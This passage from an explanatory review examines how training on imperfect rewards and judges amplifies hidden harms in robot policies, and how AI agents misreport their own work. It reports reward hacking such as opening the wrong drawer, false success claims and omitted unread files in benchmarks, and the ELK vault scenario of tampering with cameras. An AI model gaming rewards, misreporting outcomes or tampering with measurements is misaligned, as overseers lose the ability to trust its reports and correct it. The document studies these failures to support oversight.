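Engineers often penalise a policy for straying from the one that training started with, partly so that it keeps the skills it already has. Write $\pi_0(\tau)$ for the probability that the initial policy produces the trajectory $\tau$, $\pi(\tau)$ for the probability after training, and $r(\tau)$ for the reward. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

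$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[r(\tau)\bigr] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}\right].$$

The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. Here $\eta$ is the strength of training, and a higher value reduces the penalty on this divergence.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one trajectory to another can't improve the total. The reward minus the marginal penalty, $r(\tau) - \frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}$, must therefore be the same for every trajectory. Solving for $\pi$ gives

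$$\pi(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\eta r(\tau)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each trajectory's initial probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this standard result to explain why language models trained on human preferences can become more inclined to agree with a user's false beliefs.

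Suppose a robot starts with 20 per cent clean successes, 20 per cent successes with a hidden harm and 60 per cent visible failures. Successes of either kind score 1, failures score 0, and the strength is 2. Multiplying the share of each kind of success by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ gives the three outcomes weights of 1.48, 1.48 and 0.6. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the second column of figures in the table. The other columns show the results if the harmful execution scores 1.2 because it is faster, and if the judge can see the harm and scores it 0.

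| Outcome | Before training | Harm scores 1 | Harm scores 1.2 | Harm scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 20% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Harmful success | 20% | 42% | 51% | 9% |
| Visible failure | 60% | 17% | 14% | 26% |

A simple rule gives the direction in which each outcome first moves. Let $p(c)$ be the share of executions with outcome $c$. Differentiating its logarithm with respect to the strength gives, at the start of training,

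$$\left.\frac{d \log p(c)}{d\eta}\right|_{\eta=0} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r].$$

An outcome becomes more common at first if its average reward is higher than the average for the executions it is compared with, here all of them. When both successful outcomes score 1, the overall average is 0.4, so both become more common.

The average score rises as successes become more common. If the harmful success scores 1.2, the average reaches 1 at a strength of about 2.3, and clean successes become less common after that. Beyond a strength of about 7, they are rarer than before training. An engineer who counts both kinds as successes would see the success rate rise the whole time.

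Multiplying an outcome's frequency can't produce an outcome that never occurred. Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. At a strength of 2 and a top score of 1, a harm that occurs in one execution in a thousand can rise to at most about seven in a thousand. Real training is less restricted, because changing a neural network can also produce movements the initial policy never made.

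### Which hidden harms grow

In the equal-score column, training doubles the harmful share of all executions, but half of the successes are harmful both before and after training. The harmful share of successes grows only if the harm comes with something that raises the reward, such as speed or fewer dropped glasses.

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a test of software agents that could get more work done by exceeding their permissions. After training on the task reward alone, the share of attempts in which an agent violated its permissions and benefited from it rose from 12.5 to 70.8 per cent, and safe completions fell from 72.9 to 25.0 per cent. The test used 48 attempts per condition and no robots, but it matches the case in which the harmful execution scores higher.

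By the same rule, training should make some harms less common. If approval scores 1 and disapproval 0, a harm becomes more common at first only if people approve executions with that harm more often than they approve executions overall. Suppose people approve every success and no failure, and 58 per cent of failures and 22 per cent of successes break a safety limit, as in the simulated tests of Fan and colleagues. If those rates stayed fixed while training raised success from 40 to 80 per cent, the share of executions that broke a limit would fall from 44 to 29 per cent, but the share that broke a limit and were approved would double from 9 to 18 per cent.

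Training can make violations more common because a more capable robot touches more things. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports that fine-tuning three policies on safety-annotated data lowered each policy's violation rate among executions in which the robot engaged with the task. Over all executions, however, the rate rose from 16.7 to 23.8 per cent for one policy and from 16.8 to 37.3 per cent for another. Before fine-tuning, these robots had probably avoided many violations by not getting far enough to commit them.

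### Wrong drawers and right drawers

The CriticHack study (Luo et al., October 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the reweighting rule in robots. In its drawer task, a simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An execution succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If it didn't, and the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the execution was a wrong-object failure. These labels came from the simulator's record of the drawers, so they didn't depend on any reward model.

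Luo and colleagues started with a policy that had learned only from demonstrations. In 512 test executions, it succeeded in 17.2 per cent and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. They then trained copies of this policy with different rewards, running each copy through 40 rounds of 126 executions. One reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success. The control reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened.

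| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement (control) | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The control's 1.6-point change could be due to chance. Over eight runs with each reward, training on Robometer's success probability produced wrong-object failures 8.3 points more often than the control did, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.0 to 11.6. Both sets of runs used the same task, starting policy and training method, so the reward caused the difference.

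Liang and colleagues had already seen a similar error on a real robot. RoboReward often gave the full reward when the arm picked up the wrong object, which reinforced the mistake and ended attempts too early. Training with RoboReward raised the success rate from 20 to 55 per cent, while training with Robometer raised it from 20 to 85 per cent. An engineer could have noticed the disappointing success rate in that experiment, but the rising success rate in the drawer task looks like an improvement.

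Luo and colleagues then tested the simulation-trained policies on a real arm and a matching cabinet, with 120 trials for the initial policy and 120 for each reward, spread over three training runs. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2 per cent and the control policies in 10.0 per cent. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and 20.0 per cent with the control, so the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than the right one. The difference in wrong-drawer rates between Robometer and the control is imprecise, with an interval from about 4 to 25 points, but each Robometer run had more wrong-drawer failures than any control run.

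The initial policy's scores explain the result. Robometer gave the policy's successes an average score of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average over all executions was 0.32. Both outcomes scored well above average, so the rule predicts that both would become more common, even though the successes scored slightly higher.

A standard accuracy test would not have revealed this. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85 per cent of the time. But in 352 of the 424 failures the robot opened neither drawer far enough to count, and Robometer usually scored those below successes. Against wrong-object failures alone, it scored the success higher only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to executions that had opened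 the middle one. It had apparently learned to recognise a drawer being opened but not to match the drawer to the instruction.

The reweighting formula also predicted the amounts fairly closely. With its strength set to match the rise in reward, it predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The eight Robometer runs averaged increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points. New behaviour that the formula can't represent may account for part of the shortfall.

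### A prediction, a check and a repair

Luo and colleagues compared the formula with Robometer's drawer results only after training. Predicting the results in advance is a better test, so they did this for a second task, in which the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy of almost the same red stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position. It could stack the decoy more often only by stacking the target less often, so the average over all executions was the wrong comparison.

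Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two starting positions, whichever cube it was. When the decoy started in the favoured position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer's scores would make decoy stacks more common, and it raised them from 20 to 69 per cent. Training on actual success eliminated them. With the two cubes swapped, they predicted the opposite, and training on Robometer's scores reduced decoy stacks from 18 per cent to none. Their prediction also held in a third arrangement that mixed red and blue decoys, and decoy stacks again disappeared.

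An engineer can make the same comparison before training by running the initial policy, labelling each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring them all with the proposed reward. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the executions they compete with, training will probably make them more common. In the study, this took 120 to 512 labelled executions, while a single training run took 5,040. The check was correct for all nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward, and for seven of them it was made before training. Several of the nine share a task and a starting policy, so there are fewer than nine independent tests.

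In runs from another starting policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after ten rounds of training and by 3.8 points after forty, so stopping early reduced the increase but did not prevent it.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the images that Robometer scored. After each simulated execution, their software returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position, rendered the frames again and scored them again with Robometer. If the arm had pulled out the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames showed that drawer unmoved. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Training on these scores raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points, and wrong-object failures were about as common as in the control. In the stacking arrangement where decoy stacks had reached 69 per cent, it eliminated them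 and raised success from 19 to 82 per cent. On the real arm, policies trained on the new scores opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials.

Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back didn't help, so the benefit came from the reset. A cruder rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimetre, was worse than no repair. The initial policy had nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes, so the rule denied reward to nearly all of them. Successes fell from 88 to 25 of the 512 test executions.

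### From a visible mistake to a hidden one

Robometer misjudged the wrong drawer even though it was in plain view, so CriticHack doesn't show that training makes invisible harms more common. The claim that it does is an inference from the formula, which applies the same multiplier to harmful executions with the same score, whether the judge misread the picture or the picture didn't show the harm.

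One of the control results comes closer to a hidden harm. The control reward measures only the middle drawer, so it gives the same score whether or not the arm also drags the upper drawer open as a side effect. In the eight control runs, successes that opened both drawers rose by 3.7 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 6.0, while clean successes rose by 10.8. From the other starting policy, successes that opened both drawers rose by only 1.8 points, which could have been chance, so this is modest support.

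Fan and colleagues offer a related explanation for the unsafe successes in their benchmark. The policies they tested were trained to match demonstrated actions or reach an endpoint, and neither objective penalises contact force. They claim only that this explanation is consistent with their results, because they didn't compare policies before and after a change in training.

The check and the repair are less useful for hidden harms. If successes with and without a crack score the same, the check flags the crack whenever it predicts that successes will become more common, which is what engineers want from any training run. Someone must also label cracks that the pictures don't show. The re-rendering repair wouldn't affect the crack, because the glass is the object the robot was supposed to move.

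### False successes among the demonstrations

Imitation can also make harms more common. When an attempt that ended badly passes the robot's own check, the policy copies it like any other example and, as Bedi points out, gets no signal of the bad outcome.

Suppose a policy copies the approved executions exactly, and engineers repeat the filtering several times. If the judge approves a fraction $a_c$ of the executions with outcome $c$, the shares after $k$ rounds are

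$$p_k(c) = \frac{p_0(c)\, a_c^{\,k}}{\sum_{c'} p_0(c')\, a_{c'}^{\,k}}.$$

This is the reweighting formula again, with $\log a_c$ as the reward and the number of rounds as the strength. It shows why consistent mistakes matter more than random ones. If a policy succeeds 40 per cent of the time and a judge approves every success and one failure in five, 23 per cent of the approved executions are failures after one round. If the judge picks those failures at random in each round, they fall to about one execution in 2,000 after five rounds. If it always approves the same fifth of the failures, because the camera can't show what went wrong, they remain at 23 per cent however often the engineers filter.

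Generating more attempts and keeping one that the judge approves has the same limit. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves for language models that a judge's mistaken approvals limit how often the attempt kept is a real success. Here that limit would be 77 per cent. Mistaken rejections only increase the number of attempts needed.

In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested repeated filtering on a simulated arm that stacked cubes or placed them in a tray. In each round, software fitted the settings of a scripted controller to the executions that a vision-language model, acting as judge, had approved. In one arrangement, the judge tended to approve executions that left a cube on the table behind the tray. After training, these failures made up 15.4 per cent of executions, and the success rate was 75.8 per cent. When Guan and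 colleagues kept the number of mistaken approvals in each batch but assigned them to failures at random, the same failures made up only 1.2 per cent of executions, and the success rate was 92.8 per cent. The judge's own pattern of errors was clearly worse than a random one in four of the eight arrangements.

In those experiments, the judge had a known blind spot in seven arrangements, and failures in it became more common after training in only one, where the cube was behind the tray. In the other six, filtering made these failures rarer than before training, though it removed fewer of them than filtering by the simulator's true labels usually did. Filtering may also have little effect on a policy. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a chess-playing robot trained on its own successful moves as well as human demonstrations did not outperform one trained on the demonstrations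 alone by more than the noise in the tests.

Stricter filters help with visible mistakes. *VLAW* (2026) reports that a yes-or-no judge passed too many failed robot attempts, and that accepting only answers with a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these errors. But in one of Guan and colleagues' setups, a threshold of 0.995 discarded about two-thirds of the real successes in a diagnostic set, and the trained policy's success rate fell from 91.4 to 72.8 per cent.

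A filter can also consider how the robot reached the goal. *FailPatch* (2026) describes an annotator that reviewed a sheet of frames from each successful execution. It excluded 22 of 200 successful simulated executions from reuse for faults such as a visible collision or picking up the wrong object first. This filter would also miss excessive force that leaves no trace in the frames.

Even training on perfect labels can increase the proportion of remaining failures that are hidden. Guan and colleagues also trained the tray policy only on successes that the simulator had confirmed, and used the vision-language model only to record what it would have approved. Training raised the success rate from 66.8 to 97.0 per cent. In most of the remaining failures they studied, the gripper was still holding the cube just below the tray's rim, where a low front camera can't show the gap underneath. In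 a separate test, the model approved 148 of 160 cubes held this way and none of 160 held above the rim.

The model would have approved 50 per cent of the trained policy's held cubes, up from 31 per cent without training. But held cubes had become much rarer, so the ones it would have approved fell from 5.0 to 0.9 per cent of all executions. When the software refitted the controller to every execution, good or bad, more than half of the rise from 31 to 50 per cent still appeared. The controller used the same height settings for holding and releasing a cube, so learning to release lower probably lowered the held cubes too. A neural policy might not behave this way.

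## Robots' written reports of their own actions

A robot's written report is an action as well as evidence, because the robot, or the model directing it, chooses the words. The parts of the scene it describes accurately can therefore change during training, unlike the blind spot of the low front camera in the tray experiment, which stayed in the same place throughout.

### Why a report differs from a camera

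A camera produces its observation $O(s)$ from the state $s$, whereas a robot writes a report $m$ with probability $\pi(m \mid h)$, where $h$ is everything it has sensed and done so far. The robot may write "Glass placed on upper shelf" when the glass is intact, cracked or still on the counter, and training can change how often it does so in each case.

Lang and colleagues leave such reports out of their theory, but it can partly cover them if the text on the supervisor's screen counts as part of the state. In the earlier example, handling the glass quickly had a true return of 4. If the robot always adds "glass intact" and the supervisor believes it, the apparent return is 10. The robot loses no points for writing this sentence, whereas it lost 2 for turning the glass in front of the camera.

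A supervisor can still learn how far to trust reports by checking some of them. Suppose a robot succeeds in a share $p$ of its attempts, and claims success after a share $t$ of its successes and a share $f$ of its failures. The probability that a success claim is true is then

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{claim}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

If $f$ equals $t$, this reduces to $p$, and the claim adds nothing to what the supervisor already knew about the success rate. Both shares depend on the policy, so retraining the robot can make earlier estimates wrong.

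### Four reporting faults

A robot's report such as "Glass placed on the shelf, no problems" could mislead the supervisor in four ways, each requiring different evidence to establish.

| Fault | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging the outcome | The glass lies on its side behind a jar, and the model takes it to be upright | The model gives the same wrong answer when someone asks only about the scene |
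| Claiming success by default | After several failed grasps, the model stops and enters "success" | The claim stays the same whatever the final images show |
| Omitting a known side effect | The model received a torque reading that showed a hard squeeze, but reports only the placement | The side effect appears in the readings the model received |
| Contradicting its own records | The report adds "checked for cracks", but the log contains no such check | The log and the report disagree |

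Misjudgements and default claims can produce exactly the same sentence. Better images might correct a misjudgement but would do little about a default claim. An omission may not contain a single false word. Contradictions are the easiest to establish, because an engineer needs neither the true condition of the glass nor any theory of what the model intended. (Questioning a model's internal knowledge is a separate method, with difficulties of its own.)

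A report that doesn't mention a hairline crack the robot never sensed is incomplete, but it has none of these faults because the robot had no data about the crack to leave out.

### What a success claim is worth

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models know when they have completed a task. The models controlled a simulated two-armed robot through 25 tasks, such as stacking bowls and hanging up a mug, by issuing commands or writing short programs. They received colour images, joint and contact feedback, and the results of their movements. To stop, a model called a "done" function and stated whether it had succeeded. A hidden verifier then checked the physical outcome, but the model never received the result.

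Nine configurations made three attempts at each task, and 184 of the 675 attempts succeeded. Each configuration is a model and its harness, the software that passes images to the model and runs its commands. The table covers the three most successful configurations. The percentages in its last two rows are calculated from the published counts.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | Claude Opus 5, reference harness | Claude Opus 5, Claude Code |
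|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 of 75 | 37 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Failed attempts with a false success claim | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |
| Success claims that were true | 54 of 57 (95%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| False claims among failures with any claim | 3 of 17 (18%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The last row matters because some failed attempts hit a time or tool-call limit before the model could make a claim. Opus 5 claimed success after nearly half of its remaining failures. Across all nine configurations, the models made a claim after 146 failures and claimed success in 74 of those cases.

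Astra's success claims are more often true partly because it succeeds more often. If Opus 5 with the reference harness had Astra's success rate but kept its own reporting habits, about 89 per cent of its success claims would be true. If Astra succeeded in only 20 per cent of attempts and kept its reporting habits, the share of its success claims that were true would fall from 95 to about 62 per cent. A supervisor therefore shouldn't assume that the 95 per cent figure applies to harder tasks. That figure is also based on only three false claims, and each task used a single fixed scene.

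Other tests of Astra give quite different results. *ICLWorld* (2026) reports that it declared the task done in 24 per cent of its failed robot runs and gave up in the other 76 per cent. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra claimed completion in 70.9 per cent of its failed episodes, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 82.1 per cent. The tasks and control interfaces differed, so neither Astra figure should be treated as its general rate of overclaiming (reporting success on a failed task).

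In most of the false claims that Bai and colleagues found, the failure was visible in frames the model had already received, so checking the same images again might catch these claims. Bai and colleagues also found that checking each action separately doesn't guarantee that the whole task is complete. For example, a gripper can close, lift and release as commanded and still leave the glass on the wrong shelf.

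### Reporting too early, or never

An agent can also do the job and fail to report it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that scores the two separately. Models controlled an agent in simulated houses using only its first-person view, and were not told whether an action had worked. They were supposed to end every episode with a report, which software compared with the hidden state of the house. One score counted episodes in which the agent reached the goal, and another also required a correct report.

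Two of the 20 models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4 and 39.9 per cent of 1,000 episodes. When success also required a correct report, their rates were 37.1 and 17.4 per cent. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal, it used up its remaining steps without reporting, mostly by moving around. A real robot arm that kept moving like this after placing a glass could knock it over.

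Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4, both now superseded, more often had the opposite problem. They ended 69.9 and 54.0 per cent of episodes, respectively, with a report that did not match the state of the house. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, between 65 and 88 per cent of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to the target nor changed anything relevant.

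When a model claims success after making no progress, the claim looks like a default way to stop, but the model may also have misread the images. Chen and colleagues say their test can't distinguish these two explanations. In some of their tasks, the model only had to report whether a visible object was on or off, or open or closed. GPT-5.4 was correct in 72.0 per cent of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45.6 per cent, so at least some false reports probably come from misreading the images.

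In another version of the experiment, the agent received a message when an object was out of reach or its path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but episodes that ended without any report rose by 8.5 points and fully correct episodes by only 0.9. The messages may have corrected the model's belief that an action had worked, or they may only have given it a reason to keep trying. A more direct test would be to ask the model partway through whether the task is complete, without letting its answer end the episode. If it answered "no" and then reported success from the same view, misjudgement would be an unlikely explanation for the false report.

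Earlier robot agents sometimes avoided this problem because their tools signaled when they had succeeded. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a test on ten simulated tasks in which engineers removed those signals. The average scores of two systems fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1, because the agents had to decide for themselves when to stop.

### Believed and actual success

A model can misreport the outcome even when it doesn't have to interpret images. In *From Language to Action*, by Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), language models directed a simulated household robot through text. The simulator supplied the names and positions of nearby objects, and each tool's output showed whether its action had worked. The robot's first task was to put a mug, a box and a cube on a set of shelves, and its second was to swap the mug and the cube. When the model ended a task, it recorded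 the task as a success or a failure, and Shaji and colleagues compared that record with the state of the simulation.

DeepSeek V3.1 recorded success on every run. These reports were all correct on the first task, but on the swap it succeeded in only 75.5 per cent of 306 runs, so about 75 of its reports were false. Because $t$ and $f$ were both 1, its reports gave no information about which swaps had worked. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 Coder also claimed successes they hadn't achieved. Claude 4 Sonnet never failed in its 34 runs, so the study has no data on how it would report a failure. Shaji and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3.1 in a heavily compressed form, which may have worsened its judgement.

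Some models refused to start the swap. Shaji and colleagues interpret this as the models treating the task as already complete. Repeating the request up to ten times did not always help. The refusals resemble the zero-progress claims in VIGIL, but here the model had an accurate text description of the room, so poor visual perception can't be the explanation.

False reports can also affect later attempts. The robot stored each report in a searchable memory, labelled with the model's own verdict, so a failed swap could be retrieved during a similar task as an example of success. Qwen3 Coder did slightly worse on the swap as its memory filled. Shaji and colleagues suspect the false labels were the cause, though they didn't test whether correct labels would have prevented the decline. A filter that used DeepSeek V3.1's verdicts to choose training examples would keep every swap, including the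 failed ones.

If a robot usually succeeds, most of its success reports can be true even if it is poor at recognising failure. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 simulated episodes, so 92 per cent of its claims would have been true even if it had claimed success every time. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, declaring success too early was Astra's most common failure in that study.

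### What software agents leave out

A robot's report may omit something the robot detected or describe a check that never happened, and a reader can't detect either fault from a yes-or-no success claim. Studies of software agents examine these faults more directly. Because they involve no robots, they suggest what a robot's report might get wrong but don't show how often that happens.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, then checked the logs to see which files each had opened. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9 per cent of runs. In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5 per cent, it didn't mention the unopened files.

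Models differed in how often they falsely claimed to have finished a review and how often they said nothing about the missing work. Claude Opus 5 left 61 reviews incomplete. It falsely claimed complete coverage in 36 of them and disclosed the gap in the other 25. Grok 4.6 left 82 incomplete, falsely claimed complete coverage in eight and did not mention the gap in 54. Grok 4.6's reports misled the reader more often, but a check for false statements alone would make it look much more reliable than Opus 5.

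In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of 435 reports from real programming sessions. They warn that an evaluator who credits a stated success without examining the records rewards the report instead of the work. Records of programming sessions usually contain the commands and their output. A robot's log may contain every motor command but no evidence of a crack the robot caused, so comparing the report with the log would find many contradictions but miss this harm.

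### Does the stated plan match the movement?

Some robot systems also write down what they are about to do. This could help a supervisor, but only if the text is related to the robot's movements. How closely they are related depends on the system's design.

When a model writes a program that moves the arm, the program is both the plan and the command, but the arm may not carry it out. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, the robot did not complete 305 of the 2,055 actions that Astra ordered, 110 of them because the arm stalled. A supervisor who read only the program would have an inaccurate account of those movements.

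In vision-language-action models, text and actions are less closely connected. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* explains that the model $\pi_{0.5}$ first writes a subtask and then generates the actions for it. Others, including Helix and GR00T N1, pass only numbers from the part that interprets the scene to the part that moves the robot, so there is no written plan to compare with the robot's actions. Even in a model like $\pi_{0.5}$, the words might have little influence on the actions. If the training images nearly always made the next movement obvious, the network could learn to move correctly from the image alone and write a matching sentence without using it to choose the movement.

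An engineer could test whether the written subtask affects the robot's movements by replacing "pick up the glass" with "pick up the cup" while keeping the images the same. If the arm still goes to the glass, the subtask isn't controlling the choice of object. If it goes to the cup, the subtask affects that choice, but it might not affect how hard the gripper squeezes. A match between subtask and movement in ordinary runs is weaker evidence, because the image could have produced both.

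In one *ICLWorld* run, the general-purpose model Astra had to load four blocks into a box in a colour order it had seen in a demonstration. It stated the rule correctly and chose the correct first block, but couldn't get the block to settle into place. After several attempts to grasp it again, Astra gave up and reported that it couldn't correct the position. Its plan and report were both accurate, although the movement failed.

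A model may also be more willing to carry out harmful requests when it controls a robot than its text answers suggest. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites RoboHarm, a study in which six frontier models refused 72 per cent of harmful requests in text but only 18 per cent when they controlled a real arm. A supervisor who asked these models in advance how they would respond would have overestimated how often they would refuse. This is only indirect evidence about whether a vision-language-action model would follow its own written plan, because the study didn't test models of that kind or compare plans with the movements that followed.

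### When "done" is true

Even an accurate claim of success covers only whether the robot met the task's success criteria. Lyu and colleagues' verifier mostly checks where objects end up, and their analysis of failures doesn't measure grasp force. A mug that hangs on the rack therefore counts as a success even if the gripper cracked its handle.

If 22 per cent of Astra's successes broke a safety limit, as in the simulated tests of Fan and colleagues, 95 per cent of its success claims would still describe an execution that succeeded, but only about 74 per cent would describe one that also stayed within the limits. The robots and tasks were different, so this is only an illustration.

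Asking for a fuller report helps when the robot has the relevant information. A robot with a torque sensor could report the largest torque it measured, and an engineer could check the number against the log. Amin and colleagues' robot has no force readings, so it could truthfully write "no damage detected" after every hard squeeze that left no mark visible to its cameras.

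## Tampered cameras and the guarded vault

A supervisor can check a robot's report of "no damage detected" against the video, but this check is useless if the robot has also changed what the video shows. The best-known analysis of that possibility is a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond.

### A plan that looks good on camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a building called the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. (Paul Christiano also led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons.) The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does it in three steps:

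1. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would record next.
2. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgements.
3. A search procedure tries many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video scores best.

People can't follow the more complicated sequences of actions, so they rely on the camera's picture. The picture shows the diamond on its pedestal if a plan stops the thief, but also if a plan lets the thief take the diamond and makes the camera go on showing it. If stopping the thief works 95 per cent of the time and the false picture is convincing 99 per cent of the time, the search will choose the plan that fakes the picture.

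More cameras might help, but Christiano and his co-authors don't want to depend on always having enough of them. They point out that the AI already contains the information needed to reject the plan. If the predictor had not somehow taken the interference into account, it would have forecast that the camera would show an empty pedestal after the theft, not a diamond. They call the task of getting a model to report such facts eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. They restrict it to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and count an answer as a failure only if it is clearly wrong and the model clearly "knew" better. They don't define knowledge formally because they think the failures they describe are too blatant to need a definition.

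### Two reporters

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in words. People would train it on cases they fully understand, such as when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is easy to spot.

Let $a$ be the action sequence, $v$ the predicted video, and $z$ everything the predictor works out on the way to $v$. Training could produce either of two reporters:

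- The *direct translator* computes an answer $T(z)$. It finds where the predictor places the diamond and puts that into words.
- The *human simulator* computes an answer $H(a, v)$. It works out what a person who saw the actions and the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The training labels come from people who saw the actions and the video, so every label equals $H(a, v)$. In the cases people understand, $T(z)$ has the same value. Both reporters therefore make no errors in training, and more such cases can't distinguish them. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 50 cases out of 10,000, the direct translator is marked wrong on all 50, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a perfect score.

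The two reporters first give different answers when the vault's AI finds a plan that fools people. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. A human simulator leaves the owner no better off than having no reporter, because the search can still find a plan that wins approval by showing a false picture.

Unlike the labels in the glass example, the predictor here contains the information needed to resolve the ambiguity. The difficulty is training something to extract it.

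### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a world in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The breaker's world has to be possible but doesn't have to be likely.

The first proposed remedy is better training data. One person could operate the vault and try to fool another, then label the cases truthfully. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer would get this case wrong, but one that imitates a person who checks all 100 would get it right. Even the second reporter would miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

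People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world and so understand more of the vault's plans. The breaker replies that training a network to predict videos may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. The predictor might then know things that people and their assistants could learn only with far more computing power than its training took. Christiano and colleagues reject solutions that need so much extra computing power, because developers would be tempted to skip them.

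A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the model of the world that would let people predict the videos best, and have people adopt it. However, the best model might describe everything as particles, or in terms nobody recognises, and have no concept of a diamond. People could then predict the videos but couldn't tell whether the diamond was in the room.

The remaining proposals keep the same data and add a penalty that is meant to fall more heavily on the human simulator.

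| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human thinking | If the predictor is large enough, translating its concepts is more complex than imitating a person |
| Computing time | A direct translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, while a human simulator has to reason afresh | If the human reasoning needed in training is easy, imitating it may be cheaper than translating |
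| Use of results that the predictor computes late | A human simulator needs the finished video, but the diamond's position is known earlier | A thief who has disabled the camera may still be deciding whether to steal, but it is already settled that people will think the diamond is safe |
| Compatibility with many predictors | A direct translator fits the details of one predictor, while a human simulator needs only the video | A human simulator can check for one particular predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
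| Inconsistency between similar cases | A human simulator reports tampering only where people would notice it | A bad reporter can learn to give answers that look consistent |

Some of these counterexamples are weaker than others. Christiano and colleagues say that a cleverly designed dataset might make the penalty on computing time work, and that their argument against the consistency check is far from conclusive. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the problem has a solution that works in the worst case.

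The breaker may invent any possible world, so the game doesn't show that ordinary training would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, but they argue that nothing in the training guarantees it.

### A fake diamond and a false picture

The vault's AI could fool the owner by replacing the diamond with a glass copy or by interfering with the camera. If it uses a copy, the camera still accurately shows what is on the pedestal. This is staged success, like the 2017 robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Interfering with the camera is measurement tampering, which means making the sensors report a good result instead of producing one.

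The distinction affects what an inspector should check. Weighing the object on the pedestal would probably expose a glass copy, even if nobody touched the camera. To test whether the camera is showing a false picture, the inspector could hold a card in front of it and see whether the card appears in the video.

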